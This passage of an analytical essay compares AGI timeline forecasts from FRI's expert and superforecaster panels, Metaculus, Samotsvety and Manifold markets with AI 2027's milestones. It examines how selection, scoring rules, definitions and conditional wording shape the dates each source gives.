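But more time may not have changed the forecasts much. In a later FRI project, 22 people who were either very worried or very sceptical about AI risk spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Karger thought they understood each other's arguments well by the end, but their views had hardly changed. The worried group put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Yet both groups expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with probabilities of 88% and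 90%. Knowing that someone expects powerful AI this century is therefore little help in judging whether they are alarmed about it, and even less help in judging whether they expect it in 2027 or 2060.

The groups also differed in who took part. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. One commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The remaining experts may have been unusually interested in the end of the world. If so, some of the gap between 2046 and 2060 reflects who took part rather than what experts in general believed.

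### How LEAP recruits and questions its panel

FRI's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has a much larger and broader set of experts. FRI launched it in June 2025 and plans to survey the panel about once a month for three years. It looks for prominent people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, as Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues explained in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In its introduction to the panel, the Forecasting Research Institute gave the following breakdown:

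| Group | Number | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions; the rest mostly early-career or other researchers |
| AI industry | 76 | 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
| Economists | 68 | 54 professors |
| Policy researchers | 119 | Staff of organisations such as RAND, Brookings and Epoch AI |
| Superforecasters | 60 | People with top records in geopolitical forecasting |
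| US public | 1,400 | Mostly keen participants in earlier research, weighted to match the population |

The first four groups make up LEAP's 339 experts, not all of whom answer every time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports responses from 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, a very good turnout for busy people.

For most numerical questions, each panellist gives a median, a 25th percentile and a 75th percentile. For a date, the percentiles are the years by which the panellist sees a 25% and a 75% chance of the event. FRI usually reports the "median expert", which is the middle of all the experts' answers when ranked. Panellists also write explanations. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, which is reasonable for a questionnaire but very little for working out a date for AGI. FutureSearch's forecasters put far more effort into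 a single milestone.

LEAP's size makes it good at measuring disagreement. Murphy and colleagues attributed 49% of the total variation in the experts' forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and 51% to differences between experts. On one question, a quarter of the experts thought that drugs discovered with AI would account for most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter thought the share would be under 10%. A median doesn't show this kind of split. If half the panel expected AGI by 2032 and the other half by 2070, the median could fall on a date in between that hardly anyone thought likely.

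The disagreement had little to do with profession. When FRI compared groups of experts across its early questions, only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, not much more than the 5% that chance alone would produce. Economists were not reliably more sceptical than computer scientists, and people in the AI industry were not reliably more bullish. But only 20 of LEAP's industry panellists worked at the five leading companies FRI named, too few to show whether people who see the strongest unreleased models expect faster progress.

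### Wave 8's dates for AGI

The panel's forecast most directly relevant to AI 2027 comes from Wave 8, which FRI ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. AGI here means a commercially available AI that outperforms a highly skilled professional on most of the useful work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Strictly speaking, panellists forecast whether most of the panel would agree that such a system existed.

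FRI then asked in what year this would happen, assuming it happened before 2100. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

Because those years depend on AGI arriving this century, the chances they imply overall are lower. Multiplying each one by 80% gives a rough conversion:

| Experts' date | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Approximate overall chance |
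|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance would pass 50% around 2057, when the conditional chance passes 62.5%, halfway between the middle two rows. This conversion is approximate because the person with the median probability may not be the person with the median date, but it shows that the experts expect AGI slightly later than "AGI by 2050" suggests.

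In April 2025, Lifland's median date for AGI, defined as top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), was 2031. A year later, the median LEAP expert gave about a 20% chance that a system whose definition is in some ways easier to meet would exist by 2039. Small differences in wording are unlikely to fully explain so large a gap.

Wave 8 also included a nearer milestone, the first AI with an 80% time horizon of at least eight hours on METR's software tasks. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. The superforecasters' median was earlier than the experts', the opposite of what the XPT's results would suggest.

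The forecasts for the end of 2026 make the experts' date look odd. The longest 80% horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. At that pace the horizon would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. A date of 2028 allows for some slowing down, but 2030 requires growth to slow sharply almost as soon as 2026 is over. (These are medians of two separate questions, so perhaps few individual experts held both views.)

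While panellists were still answering, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the medians of the other two groups.

### How far the panel has moved since 2025

LEAP's other advantage is that the same people answer the same question more than once. In the summer of 2025, and again in Wave 8, FRI asked how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The rise of humans is at level 10.

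Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' mean rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's mean barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. Superforecasters most often chose level 7 as the most likely in 2025 and level 8 in 2026. The share of experts who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

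Individual forecasts moved in both directions. Over nine months in which AI improved quickly, about 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, while 11% lowered it by more than one, concluding that AI would matter less than they had thought. The other 74% stayed within a level of their earlier answer. Still, by Wave 8 the average expert gave a 35% chance of level 9 or 10 by 2040, and the average superforecaster gave 31.5%. Many of them thought AI might soon matter as much as farming, even though their median date for AGI was around the middle of the century.

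Superforecasters' estimates have changed more than experts' since 2022. In the XPT, the median superforecaster gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In Wave 8, superforecasters gave an 80% chance of AGI this century, with a median date of 2047 if it does arrive, which implies about a 40% chance by 2047. The experts' figure for 2050 changed little, from 45.5% to about 40%. Superforecasters gave much lower odds than experts in 2022, but they now expect AGI very slightly sooner.

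The three-year difference between 2047 and 2050 doesn't mean much, because the experts put a quarter of their conditional probability before 2039 and another quarter after 2065. The two projects also surveyed quite different experts. Many in the XPT had a professional interest in catastrophes, while LEAP's include economists and policy researchers of many kinds. FRI recruited the superforecasters from much the same pool both times, so the change in their estimates is the more convincing part of the reversal.

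The reversal also applies to dates but not to AI's likely impact, which superforecasters still rated a little lower than experts did. In LEAP's first three waves, superforecasters expected less progress than experts on 26% of the relevant questions and more on only 4%, with no clear difference on the rest. For example, the median expert thought self-driving cars would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the median superforecaster thought 8%. Superforecasters may now expect AI's abilities to arrive early but its use in the economy to lag, which would fit all of these answers.

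FRI has since published two more waves that do not update the AGI dates. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes Wave 9, which covered catastrophes, cybercrime and threats to democracy. Wave 10 ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026 and appears to be the latest with published results, so none of LEAP's published forecasts were made after November 2026. Wave 8's dates are about six months older than the AI Futures Project's November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027.

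*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, FRI's report on Wave 10, gives forecasts that assume different rates of AI progress up to 2030. If progress was rapid, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades, and saw a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. Growth of 5% would be extraordinary for rich countries, but very modest for a world that had had superintelligence for over twenty years, as AI 2027's would have by then. Many panellists therefore disagree with AI 2027 about what very capable AI would do, as well as about when it will arrive.

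### What the panellists know and how well they forecast

AI 2027's dates depend on how much AI speeds up research inside a few companies. LEAP's experts know a great deal about AI, economics and policy, but most of them don't work at those companies and have to judge from published models and benchmarks. Adding more outsiders to the panel wouldn't change that, even though FRI asked about AI research and development in Wave 4. On whether AI can find good research ideas, a few dozen people who use the best models for research every day might know more than the other 300 experts combined. They might also all be wrong in the same direction if they overestimate how useful their own tools are.

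Superforecasters have a track record only on short-range questions. FRI hoped the XPT would show whether the people who were best at near-term questions held particular views about the distant future. Once 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, FRI checked this in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* and found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. The superforecasters were about as accurate overall as the experts were in their own fields, but they underestimated AI progress more than the experts did.

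FRI's analysis compared forecasters' accuracy with their views on risk, not with their dates for AGI, so accurate forecasters could conceivably have had distinctive timelines. But it removes the simplest reason for preferring the late dates superforecasters gave in 2022, which was that good forecasters are generally better at predicting the more distant future. It also gives no reason to prefer the earlier dates they gave in 2026. Some evidence about the accuracy of these dates will come in 2030, when the first deadline on the Bostrom question arrives.

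## Metaculus, prediction markets and self-selected forecasting groups

The AGI dates on Metaculus and Manifold come from people who chose to take part, whereas FRI selects its panelists. The self-selected groups have given much earlier dates than FRI's panels.

### How Metaculus arrives at a date

Metaculus forecasters answer a question about a date by spreading probability over the years in which the event might happen. Metaculus combines their forecasts into a community prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. A forecast stays in the pool until its owner changes or withdraws it, so without the weighting, today's AGI dates would still partly reflect what people thought in 2020. Forecasters earn points for accuracy and don't buy or sell anything, so Metaculus isn't a prediction market.

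Metaculus has weighted newer forecasts much more heavily, numbering forecasters from the oldest active forecast (n = 1) to the newest and giving each a weight proportional to e^√n. The main AGI question has about 1,900 forecasters, and the newest 60 or so forecasts would carry half of the total weight under this formula, so a few dozen people can move the date by years.

Metaculus forecasters also have little to gain from an accurate AGI forecast. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the site averages a forecaster's score over all the time between a question's opening and its scheduled close. If the event happens early, the score for the remaining time is zero. The main AGI question opened in August 2020 and closes in December 2199. If AGI arrived in November 2030, the question would have run for about 10 of its 179 years, and someone who had averaged an excellent 100 points until then would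 finish with fewer than 6.

The zeros stop forecasters from gaining by exaggerating the chance of an early arrival at first and lowering it later. The rules therefore reward honest forecasts, but on a question this long they barely reward careful ones. The scoring doesn't bias the date in either direction. The incentives are worse on a related question, where 168 forecasters put the chance of human extinction within five years of AGI at 1%, because anyone who gave a high probability and was right would not be alive to collect the points.

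Lifland made a similar complaint in September 2022, when Samotsvety (2022), the forecasting group he helps lead, published its forecasts about AI. He gave little weight to Metaculus's AI forecasts because the platform rewarded shallow forecasts on many questions and included forecasts from anyone who made an account. He guessed that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters had done as much work as reading one long report on AI risk. Metaculus changed its main scoring system in late 2023, but forecasters still get very little reward for long-running questions.

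### Metaculus' AGI dates from 2020 to 2026

Metaculus has two main AGI questions. The first is about "weakly general" AI, which has to pass a set of tests. The second is about "general" AI, which has to meet a stricter standard that includes some robotics. The second is closer to what AI 2027 means by AGI.

In 2020 the median forecast for general AI was about 50 years away, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of AGI forecasts by Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours. By 11 October 2022 the median had moved to 2039, with a 29% chance by 2030, according to Epoch AI's review of timelines. The table compares these and later forecasts with the views of AI 2027's authors at about the same time.

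| Reading | General AI: median (25% and 75% dates) | AI 2027's authors at about that time | Source for the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | Lifland: around 2060 for transformative AI (2021) | 80,000 Hours |
| October 2022 | 2039 | Lifland: 2050 for transformative AI (July) | Epoch AI |
| April 2025 | 2031 | TED-AI: 2028 (Kokotajlo), 2031 (Lifland) | AI 2027 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 (October 2028, June 2045) | AC: late 2029 (Kokotajlo, December) | Metaculus |
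| June 2026 | February 2033 (March 2029, June 2041) | AC: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland), both from April | Metaculus |
| October 2026 | November 2030 (March 2028, October 2036) | SAR: likely in 2027; TED-AI: 35–65% before 2028 (November) | Metaculus |

In 2022 the crowd's median was 2039, eleven years earlier than Lifland's, although the two forecasts were for different milestones. By April 2025 his median for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) was as early as the crowd's median for general AI.

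Metaculus forecasters gave considerable weight to general AI arriving well before their median date. In February 2025, two months before AI 2027 appeared, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a median of April 2030, with a 25% chance by October 2026 and a 75% chance by April 2038. Differences of a few months mean little, since *Forecasting AGI* (Ånestrand, 2025) recorded a median of mid-2030 at the start of that month. The February figures imply roughly a one-in-three chance of general AI by the end of 2027, when the scenario has superintelligence, so by this forecast its timeline was fast but not far-fetched.

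Metaculus' median then moved later, to July 2032 in its August 2025 figures and June 2033 by late October, and 80,000 Hours still found 2033 in February 2026. The AI 2027 team also moved its estimates later in 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, cited a combined estimate from Metaculus and Manifold that gave even odds of AGI by 2030. That was about three years earlier than the median on Metaculus' own general AI question at the time, so the platforms' estimate could be 2030 or 2033, depending on which questions one counts.

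Metaculus' forecast for weakly general AI moved earlier, then later. When The Decoder reported on the question, the median was January 2026, about 25 years earlier than in early 2020, which puts the original forecast near 2051. By December 2024 the date was December 2026. It was May 2027 in July 2025, according to Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), and June 2028 in June 2026, about two years away, as it had been in December 2024.

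Both dates moved sharply earlier in the following months. By October 2026 the crowd expected weakly general AI in September 2027, and its date for general AI was 27 months earlier than in June. The page listed about 1,900 forecasters on the general AI question in both months, so newcomers probably didn't cause the shift. Given the weighting, a few dozen regulars could have caused it by revising their forecasts. The crowd moved before the AI 2027 team published its November forecast, so it can't have been copying that one. The team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* had reported only slightly earlier dates in August.

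A large gap still remains. In October the crowd gave just under a 25% chance of general AI before 2028, while Lifland and colleagues gave 35% to 65% for TED-AI in November. Timing may explain part of the gap, since Lifland and colleagues changed their estimates mainly because of a METR report on how much faster Anthropic was making AI progress. The crowd's forecast after the same report would be a better comparison than its October figure.

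The crowd's forecasts also don't fit together well. On a third question, about the time between weakly general AI and the first superintelligence, the median in October 2026 was 28 months. Adding that to September 2027, the crowd's date for weakly general AI, gives January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before the crowd's date for general AI. Medians from different questions don't have to add up, only 357 people had answered this one, and the robotics requirement may make the general AI date later. Still, someone who wants to know when Metaculus forecasters expect AI to surpass people could get two quite different answers. The 28-month median is fairly short, though the 25% and 75% values run from about eight months to almost ten years. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median in 2025 was 13 months from a superhuman coder (SC) to superintelligence.

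### Samotsvety's two rounds

Samotsvety is much smaller than Metaculus and more selective. Lifland, Misha Yagudin and Nuño Sempere started it by competing together in a forecasting tournament, then invited people with very strong records elsewhere. A few members are also superforecasters. Most had at least skimmed a long report on AI risk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which the group discussed over several weekly meetings. About five had some expertise in AI.

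In September 2022, eleven members' combined forecast gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100. Their individual answers to the 20-year question ranged from 10% to 70%. Lifland combined them by dropping the highest and lowest and taking the geometric mean of the odds.

The group met again on 21 January 2023, this time with eight forecasters. Samotsvety (2023) reported these averages:

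| Forecast | Average | Lowest and highest individual answers |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2030 | 31% | 20% and 40% |
| AGI by 2050 | 63% | 44% and 75% |
| AGI by 2100 | 81% | 67% and 93% |
| Year with even odds of AGI | 2041 | 2034 and 2060 |

Some writers instead quote 28% by 2030. Epoch AI got that figure, and a median of 2043, from the same January forecasts by fitting a curve to each person's answers and combining the curves in a different way. The 2022 round had no figure for 2030.

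Samotsvety's estimate of the chance of AGI by late 2042 rose from 32% to about 50% in four months, a larger change than the group implied by describing its earlier forecasts as "a bit lower". But the definition of AGI also changed. In 2022 it meant AI that transformed the world as profoundly as cheap, full replacements for human labour would, while in 2023 it meant AI that could pass for a well-informed person with experts on call, before judges trying to expose it. The 2023 definition is probably easier to meet, and nobody asked the group both questions in the same round, so it is unclear how much its views changed.

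The members said they made the move because they had spent more time with the latest AI systems and had seen Microsoft negotiating to put billions more into OpenAI. They had also begun to rely less on general formulas for how long inventions take and more on thinking through AI progress year by year, including the chance of a war over Taiwan, though some still gave the formulas substantial weight.

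Samotsvety's average forecast of a 31% chance of AGI by 2030 was bold for January 2023, but still much more cautious than AI 2027. The year by which the group gave AGI a 50% chance was a decade later than Lifland's median in April 2025. Lifland took part in Samotsvety's discussions, so the group's estimate is not fully independent of his.

### Markets on AI 2027's own claims

Manifold's users have written markets specifically about the scenario. The largest set is in Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026*, which had 61 traders in March 2026. Its creator chose near-term claims because the scenario's authors were less sure about anything after 2026. The March prices were:

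| Claim | Price |
|---|---|
| Leading AI company has $45 billion in annual revenue in 2026 | 70% |
| Mainstream view shifts from waiting for the hype to fade to accepting AI as the next big thing | 62% |
| AI can do everything taught in a computer science degree | 48% |
| A public model trained with 10²⁷ operations by the end of 2025 | 28% |
| China nationalises AI research | 9% |

The creator promised to avoid questions that would be impossible to resolve accurately, but a question that depends on "the mainstream narrative" is nearly so. The claim about training still traded at 28% more than two months after its deadline, presumably because companies seldom publish how much computing power they used. The prices therefore partly reflect bets on what the creator will decide. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains about this weakness in both prediction markets and Metaculus,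 where a technicality in the rules can determine the result.

The market closest to AI 2027's main prediction is Manifold's *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans*, which covers coding ability by January 2027. It resolves "yes" only if an AI agent can completely replace any human developer in all their technical work, including designing and monitoring systems but excluding work specific to AI research. Early trading was around 40%, and a single purchase of ten units of play money raised the price from 39% to 45%.

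Despite its title, this market is a poor test of the scenario. The scenario's SC arrives two months after the market's deadline, so the market could resolve "no" even if events followed the scenario exactly. The resolution rule also omits the SC's thirtyfold advantages in speed and numbers, and adds monitoring duties that Lifland and Jurkovic's definition doesn't mention. One early trader bought "no" because they thought a "yes" would mean everyone was doomed.

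Manifold also has a copy of Metaculus' question on general AI, with the same rules. *When will the first general AI system be devised* showed an expected date of 2036 in April 2025 and still did a year later, with the same 23 traders. An expected date is an average, and a few very late possibilities can push it years later, so it should fall after Metaculus' median. But the lack of movement over a year of rapid AI progress suggests that hardly anyone was paying attention to the market.

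### Interest in AI and knowledge of it

Self-selected groups give earlier dates, perhaps because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to forecast it, or because people who spend a lot of time forecasting it learn more about AI. The first explanation would be a reason to trust their dates less, and the second would be a reason to trust them more.

Todd's review for 80,000 Hours compares the knowledge, forecasting skill and likely biases of five groups. Leaders of AI companies see the next systems first, but they have reasons to hype them. Published AI researchers are less selected for optimism but have no special skill at forecasting. Metaculus' users and Samotsvety forecast well in the near term, but both groups seem to attract people who already find AI important. The superforecasters in FRI's 2022 tournament (the XPT) were skilled forecasters with no special interest in AI, but they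 knew less about it. Todd gave every group some weight and concluded that AGI before 2030 was a realistic possibility, but that expert opinion could neither establish it nor rule it out.

His summary table has the year by which each group saw a 25% chance of AGI, which was 2027 for Metaculus, about 2029 for Samotsvety and 2047 for the XPT superforecasters. But the Metaculus forecast dates from January 2025, after two years of rapid progress that the XPT's participants never saw. It also lists all three under one definition, although Samotsvety's had no robotics requirement. Forecasts made within about three months of each other give a fairer comparison:

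| Group | Date made | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | October 2022 | 2039 |
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | 2041 |
| XPT experts | October 2022 | 2046 |
| XPT superforecasters | October 2022 | 2060 |

Todd's pattern holds, as the two self-selected groups gave dates about 20 years earlier than the superforecasters did. Metaculus gave the earliest date, even though its question included robotics and its forecasters, unlike Samotsvety's, hadn't yet seen ChatGPT.

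Differences in wording can't account for all of the disagreement between forecasting groups. Samotsvety's 2022 definition was almost the same as the one in FRI's follow-up survey that winter. Samotsvety gave AGI a 32% chance by 2042, while the survey's median superforecaster gave it only 13% by 2070.

Lifland's separate figures for the five Samotsvety members who hadn't been heavily involved in the effective altruism movement before joining offer a small check on whether this reflects bias. These five gave a 26% chance of AGI within 20 years, compared with 32% for the whole group, and a 77% chance by 2100, compared with 73%. They differed much more on the chance that AGI would cause an existential catastrophe, which they put at 23%, compared with 38% for the whole group. Ties to the movement seem to have affected the group's estimates of the risk more than its dates. But five people are too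 few to settle the matter, and these five had still chosen to discuss AI risk for weeks with Lifland and his colleagues.

Short-range questions offer a better test of whether interest in AI makes self-selected forecasters overestimate its progress, because the outcomes are now known. In one Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and some other indicators, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. People who chose to answer a survey on AI progress in 2025 did well. Epoch AI found that their median forecast was 40% on a hard mathematics benchmark, against an actual 40.7%, and 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity benchmark.

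General superforecasters have done worse. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of results. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, and that AI experts were somewhat closer to the results. Todd had joined FRI's LEAP panel and was more bullish than most of its members. The results fell within his stated range for three of his five formal forecasts, and the other two forecasts were much too slow.

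So on questions a year or two away, forecasters interested in AI seem to have gained more accuracy from their knowledge than they lost to bias. The late dates that superforecasters gave in 2022 deserve less weight than Todd's review gave them, particularly now that FRI has asked superforecasters again and got earlier answers. It is less clear that enthusiasts' knowledge outweighs their bias when they forecast AGI itself. Someone who follows every new model has an advantage in predicting next year's benchmark scores, but may be no better than anyone else at judging how much AI would still lack after passing every benchmark.

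## How much of the gap comes from different definitions and question wording

AI 2027's dates are earlier than the others partly because the forecasters were answering different questions. One source uses "AGI" to mean a program that can pass four tests, and another uses it to mean a commercial product that outdoes skilled professionals in every office job. AI 2027's main milestone, the superhuman coder (SC), isn't AGI. Correcting for these differences narrows some of the gaps and widens others.

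### What each source forecasts

The AI Futures Project has largely replaced the term AGI with narrower milestones, and the notes to its December 2025 model give an exact test for each. The table compares these milestones with the SC, as Lifland and Jurkovic defined it, and with the AGI questions from Metaculus, FRI's 2022 tournament (the XPT) and FRI's current panel (LEAP).

| Milestone | What the AI must do | Cost limit | Where it must exist | Who decides |
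|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC | All coding in AI research, 30 times faster than the best engineer | 30 times as many agents as engineers, on 5% of the company's computing power | Inside the leading company | Nobody named |
| AC | All the company's coding, as productively as its human coders without AI | 5% of the company's computing power | Inside the leading company | Nobody named |
| SAR | The work of an AC, plus choosing experiments as well as a staff of top researchers | 5% of computing power for coding, 1% for research | Inside the leading company | Nobody named |
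| TED-AI | 95% of US remote jobs, after three months' preparation | Any tenth of those jobs on half of US AI computing power | Anywhere | Nobody named |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Pass a set of tests without robotics | None stated | Publicly described | The developer or, in a dispute, three people |
| Metaculus, general AI | Pass four tests, one of them robotic | None stated | Publicly described | The developer or three people |
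| XPT's AGI | Whatever Nick Bostrom would call AGI | Left to Bostrom | Left to Bostrom | Bostrom |
| LEAP's AGI | Beat a 90th-percentile professional on 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Five times the cost of human labour | On the market | Most LEAP panellists |

LEAP's AGI and top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) are the closest match, and neither definition is clearly harder to meet. An AI that equalled the best human experts in 95% of remote jobs but failed in the rest would be a TED-AI, but it would miss LEAP's standard, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI that was slightly better than a 90th-percentile professional at everything would meet LEAP's standard without being a TED-AI. LEAP is much stricter on cost. A TED-AI could use half of the country's AI computing power to do a tenth of the country's remote jobs, which might cost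 far more than paying people to do them.

Even the Forecasting Research Institute describes its definition of AGI in two ways. A footnote in its summary of the results defines AGI as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is close to a TED-AI and differs from what the full definition requires.

The general AI question on Metaculus is unlike the others. It requires a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test involving text, images and audio, average 90% on an exam covering many fields, solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt, and assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. As 80,000 Hours argues, this is both too strict and too lenient. It would exclude an AI that had taken over all AI research but couldn't build the model car, and include one that passed all four tests but couldn't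 carry out a long project or have a new scientific idea. The Metaculus date could therefore be earlier or later than AI 2027's milestones for reasons unrelated to how fast forecasters expect AI to improve.

The sources also differ in who decides whether the milestone has been reached. A credible statement from the developer can settle either Metaculus question. Metaculus (2023) leaves disputes over weakly general AI to a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. For LEAP, most of its large panel must agree. AI 2027's milestones have no judge, and outsiders would struggle to judge them because a company with an automated coder (AC) may not tell anyone.

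One of AI 2027's milestones has also become easier to reach. In the scenario, a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) must be thirty times as fast and thirty times as numerous as the company's researchers. The AI Futures Project dropped both requirements in December 2025, so an SAR now only has to match the productivity of top researchers. Its November 2026 forecast of an SAR in 2027 therefore appears closer to the scenario's August 2027 date than it is.

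### How far a change of milestone moves a date

The same group of forecasters can give different dates depending on how a question defines AI. On 31 October 2022, according to Hadshar, the Metaculus medians were 2028 for weakly general AI and 2040 for general AI, a difference of 12 years. By October 2026 the two dates were September 2027 and November 2030, about three years apart. Definitions mattered much more when the crowd thought AGI was far away, so they could explain more of the gap in older comparisons.

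The choice of milestone has made little difference to the AI 2027 team's dates. With Lifland's settings, the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder (AC) and about a year later for the more demanding superhuman coder (SC). The project's switch from SC to AC as its headline milestone therefore made the headline date about a year earlier than it would otherwise have been. Extending the milestone from coding to nearly all mental work (TED-AI) also added little. In April 2025, Lifland's median was 2030 for SC and 2031 for TED-AI, and Kokotajlo's was 2028 for both.

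LEAP's experts gave a median of 2030 for an AI with an 80% time horizon of eight hours on software tasks, and 2050 for AGI. An eight-hour horizon is well short of an SC, but twenty years is still a very long time to get from there to AGI if AI speeds up AI research in the way AI 2027 describes. Kokotajlo considers the difference between a coding milestone and AGI mostly a detail, while the typical LEAP expert thinks most of the progress needed for AGI comes after the coding milestone. They disagree about what happens once AI can write the code, rather than about definitions.

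The difference between internal and public systems is small by comparison. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that companies' best internal models were 1.2 months ahead of their public ones, with an 80% interval from about a week to six months. Anthropic's Mythos Preview fits this estimate. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic began using the model internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it six weeks later, on 7 April. Only about 40 organisations had access at that point, so a forecast about a commercially available system would need to allow for a longer delay. If companies start keeping their best models to themselves, the delay could grow from months to years.

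### Dates that depend on a condition

Lifland and Jurkovic's model-based dates assume that no government or company deliberately slows AI down, supply chains keep working, and no catastrophe occurs, such as a nuclear war, pandemic or solar flare. Their "all-things-considered" dates, which allow for these possibilities and for mistakes in the models, were one to three years later. Schwarz pointed out in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* that AI 2027's headline result was the version that makes these assumptions, which puts much more probability on 2027. Comparing that result with a Metaculus date means comparing a forecast that leaves out wars and regulation with one that should include them.

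For more than a year, it was unclear whether AI 2027's forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project admitted that its supplementary materials had implied they did, although some authors had explicitly assumed there would be no slowdowns. The project now assumes in all its forecasts that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. It is unclear which assumption it used for its April medians for an AC.

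The condition could explain a good part of the gap with Metaculus. In November 2026, Lifland and his colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, while the crowd in October had given just under 25% for general AI. If there were a 30% chance (an invented figure) of a slowdown long enough to rule out 2027, the team's lowest forecast would fall to 24.5%, about the same as the crowd's. The highest would fall only to about 45%, so that forecaster would still disagree with the crowd.

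LEAP's dates also look earlier because they are conditional. The experts' median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 falls to about 40% and the median moves to around 2057.

That year is quite sensitive to the 80% chance of AGI this century. At 90%, the overall median would be about 2053, and at 70%, about 2063. Below 50%, the median would not fall within this century.

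The conversion also treats the panel's medians as though they all came from one person. Take three invented panellists:

| Panellist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Second | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Third | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| **Median** | **80%** | **50%** | **50%** |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, but the true median of the overall chances is 50%. If the first and third panellists swapped their answers in the middle column, the overall chances would be 16%, 50% and 36%, with a median of 36%. Multiplying the medians can therefore give a result that is too low or too high, and only FRI, which has each person's answers, could calculate the exact figure. People who are confident that AGI will come this century probably also tend to expect it sooner, as in the table, so 2057 may be somewhat too late.

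Removing the conditions from both sides would move AI 2027's model-based dates one to three years later and the LEAP experts' date about seven years later, so it wouldn't close the gap between them.

### The dispute over LEAP's 2030 scenarios

In the summer of 2025, LEAP's first survey described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, the survey's closest match to AI 2027, AI outdoes any human software engineer, finishes years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer. FRI reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid progress and a 28% chance to slow progress.

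The survey asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened, rather than how likely each scenario was. Critics pointed out that these are different quantities, just as a candidate's expected share of the vote differs from the candidate's chance of winning. Someone who was sure that 30% of the panel would choose "slow" and someone who thought 30% was only slightly more likely than not would give the same answer.

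Suppose, for example, that a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. Her average forecast for the share is 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 15%, or 29%. FRI scored answers by their squared error, so her best answer is 29%, even though she puts the chance of rapid progress at 20%. If FRI had scored answers by their absolute error, her best answer would have been 15%.

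Few panellists are likely to have done this calculation, especially since the question was three and a half pages long. At least one superforecaster said afterwards that he had misread it and given his own probabilities. The results therefore probably mix predicted shares with ordinary probabilities, and nobody can separate them.

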